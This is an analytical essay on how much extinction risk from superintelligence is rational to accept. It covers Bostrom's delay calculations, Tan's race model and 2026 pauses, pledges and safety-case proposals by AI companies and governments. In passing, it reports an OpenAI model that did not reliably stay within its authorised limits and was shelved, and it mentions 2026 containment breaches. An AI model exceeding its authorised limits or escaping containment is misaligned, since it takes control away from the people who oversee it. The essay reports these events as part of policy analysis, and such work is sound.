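Longer lives would justify accepting more risk, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Suppose AI halved the annual chance of death from 1% to 0.5% and did nothing else. Life expectancy would double from 100 years to 200, and someone who only wanted to maximise her life expectancy would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 50%. If she counted each future year for 1% less than the year before, she would still accept up to 25%. Jones likewise finds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI saves lives as well as raising consumption.

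In the model, the planner can stop AI whenever she likes, and the yearly risk never changes. If people can't switch AI off later, the gains from a few years of growth have to justify a risk that continues. And if safety research lowers the risk, waiting before starting may be better than either running AI now or banning it.

### Counting the deaths during a delay

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the strongest case for moving quickly to save lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

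His simplest calculation gives the average person another 40 years without superintelligence. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, and could expect about 1,400 more years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years instead, the limit would be 33%.

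People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed proportion every year and calculates which delay would give people alive today the most years of life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following results, among many others. The last column discounts future years of life by 3% a year.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 10% a year, with discounting |
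|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | No delay |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 15.8 years |

The delays are longest when progress is steady but slow. If safety improves quickly, the work is soon done, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little. Rearranging Bostrom's formula shows how much danger he would accept. Without discounting, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

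(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the annual chance of dying now, m₁ is the chance after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk is falling. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula says to launch at a 19% chance of killing everyone.

I think the 2.5% is too high for this purpose. It gives the right average lifespan, but most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Using 0.8% in the formula, it is best to wait until the risk is about 6%, and the best delay for a starting risk of 20% becomes about 11 years instead of eight months.

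He advises moving quickly towards systems that could become superintelligent, then pausing before using them widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the real system to study, so a pause of months or a few years at that stage should achieve the most. This advice assumes that developers can contain such a system while they study it, which is harder to believe after the breaches of 2026.

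The surgery comparison also overlooks that a patient decides for herself, whereas a company launching superintelligence would decide for everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that old and ill people have more reason to want an early launch than young and healthy people. His calculation also allows the risk to be read as the share of people who die. On that reading, killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would count as no worse than carrying on as we are. His later versions soften this result by giving less weight to extra years in an already long life.

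*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom's earlier argument about future generations would justify far longer delays, but he says the newer paper sets that perspective aside and doesn't support any particular policy. One reader predicts in a comment that people will quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as mostly in favour of rushing ahead, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

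Using an older model, Binder (2021) reached a milder conclusion in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. It could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent from deploying AGI, Binder found, because other dangers accumulate during a delay. Binder also worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

These models show that Gardiner's condition about gains is not met for anyone who expects AI to cure most diseases. But a temporary ban would only delay those gains. The loss from delay is much smaller for people who doubt that superintelligence would cure ageing, or who expect ordinary medicine and less powerful AI to provide many of the same benefits. Bostrom accepts that good anti-ageing treatments from another source would justify a much longer wait.

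### Why one country's caution may achieve little

A country that refuses to build superintelligence avoids the danger only if its rivals refuse too. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two rivals in which the winner takes the whole prize. Launching costs I. With probability π (pi) the AI is safe and the winner gains V, and otherwise both sides suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The two payoffs are

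launching first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

waiting while the rival launches: −(1 − π)D

The expected damage from the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Launching is better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes over which countries race even though they expect to lose by it. This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

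Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. A more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive.

The cancellation depends on assuming that if one side waits, the other will certainly launch and be just as likely to cause a catastrophe. The table adds a case in which the rival has a 10% chance of holding back. Its figures are invented, including a 90% chance that the AI is safe and a launch cost of 10.

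| | Prize needed if D is 1,000 | Prize needed if D is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| To race a rival who will certainly launch | 11 | 11 |
| To race a rival with a 10% chance of holding back | 22 | 122 |
| For the country that launches to gain on average | 122 | 1,122 |
| For the two countries together to gain on average | 233 | 2,233 |

Even a small chance that the rival will hold back makes the size of the catastrophe matter again. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues in which mutual restraint is stable if the danger exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model applies before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

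A country has more reason to race if it trusts its own AI more than its rival's. If it believes that its AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 88%, the catastrophe no longer cancels out and counts in favour of racing. When D is 1,000, the two-point difference is worth 20, so the country should launch even if the prize is worth nothing. The people most worried about a catastrophe may therefore race hardest, as long as they trust themselves more than their rivals.

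Neither maximin nor a burden of proof helps a country in this position. The worst outcome is the same whether it launches or waits, and proving its own system safe doesn't stop a rival from launching an unsafe one. Tan suggests changing the payoffs. Developers could deposit a large sum that they would forfeit if they launched without an independent safety certificate, though a deposit large enough to end the race would be more than anyone could pay. Rivals could also agree to share the prize. In the example with D at 1,000, the loser would have to get about 48% of it for both sides to be as careful as is best for them jointly. Inspections would ease the race in its early stages, but near the end the losing side might learn from them that it has to launch immediately.

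### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Tan's model predicts this choice, since a company that paused without a lead would give up the prize and leave the danger almost unchanged. Bostrom thinks a pause in which the leader uses up its advantage is one of the safer kinds, because it ends on its own when a rival catches up, but he puts present leads at a few months at most.

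OpenAI paused training several times after the Hugging Face attack. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week halt to some training of its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. A few days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated at the highest level of danger for hacking. After the 20 September incident, it paused training and much other work on its most capable models, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of a successor that didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits.

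Tan predicts that limited disasters will not slow the race, because the prize will be just as large. The pauses are some evidence against this, but they were short, and OpenAI released a more capable model between them.

OpenAI has also called for *safety cases* before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Regulators already ask for them in industries such as nuclear power.

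On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

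The US government refused to impose one. President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce.

These measures differ in whether a developer must show that its work is safe before continuing, and in who judges whether it is safe.

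| Measure | What the developer must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | That superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and that the public accepts it | Scientists and the public |
| Anthropic's earlier pledge | That its safeguards are adequate | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | The same, but only when it has a significant lead | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's September pause | That it has additional safeguards | OpenAI |
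| Safety cases before further training | That continuing is safe enough | Whoever reviews the safety case |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Nothing in advance | Nobody has to approve the work |
| White House accord | Nothing in advance | Nobody has to approve the work |

Only the October 2025 statement clearly moves the burden of proof to developers and lets others judge whether they have met it. Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's pause put the burden on the company, but the company can decide that it has met its own standard or change that standard, as Anthropic did. Evaluators and auditors can supply better evidence, but they shift the burden only if work has to stop when they are not satisfied.

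Safety cases could shift the burden of proof to developers if an independent regulator had the power to reject them. The regulator could start by asking for evidence that a system will stay contained during training and testing, since developers can demonstrate containment with the systems they already have. Requiring proof that no future system could cause extinction would amount to a ban, because nobody knows how to prove that. A US regulator could also ease the competitive pressure between American companies, because a company that paused would know that its domestic rivals faced the same test. Easing the pressure from Chinese companies would require an agreement that both governments could verify.
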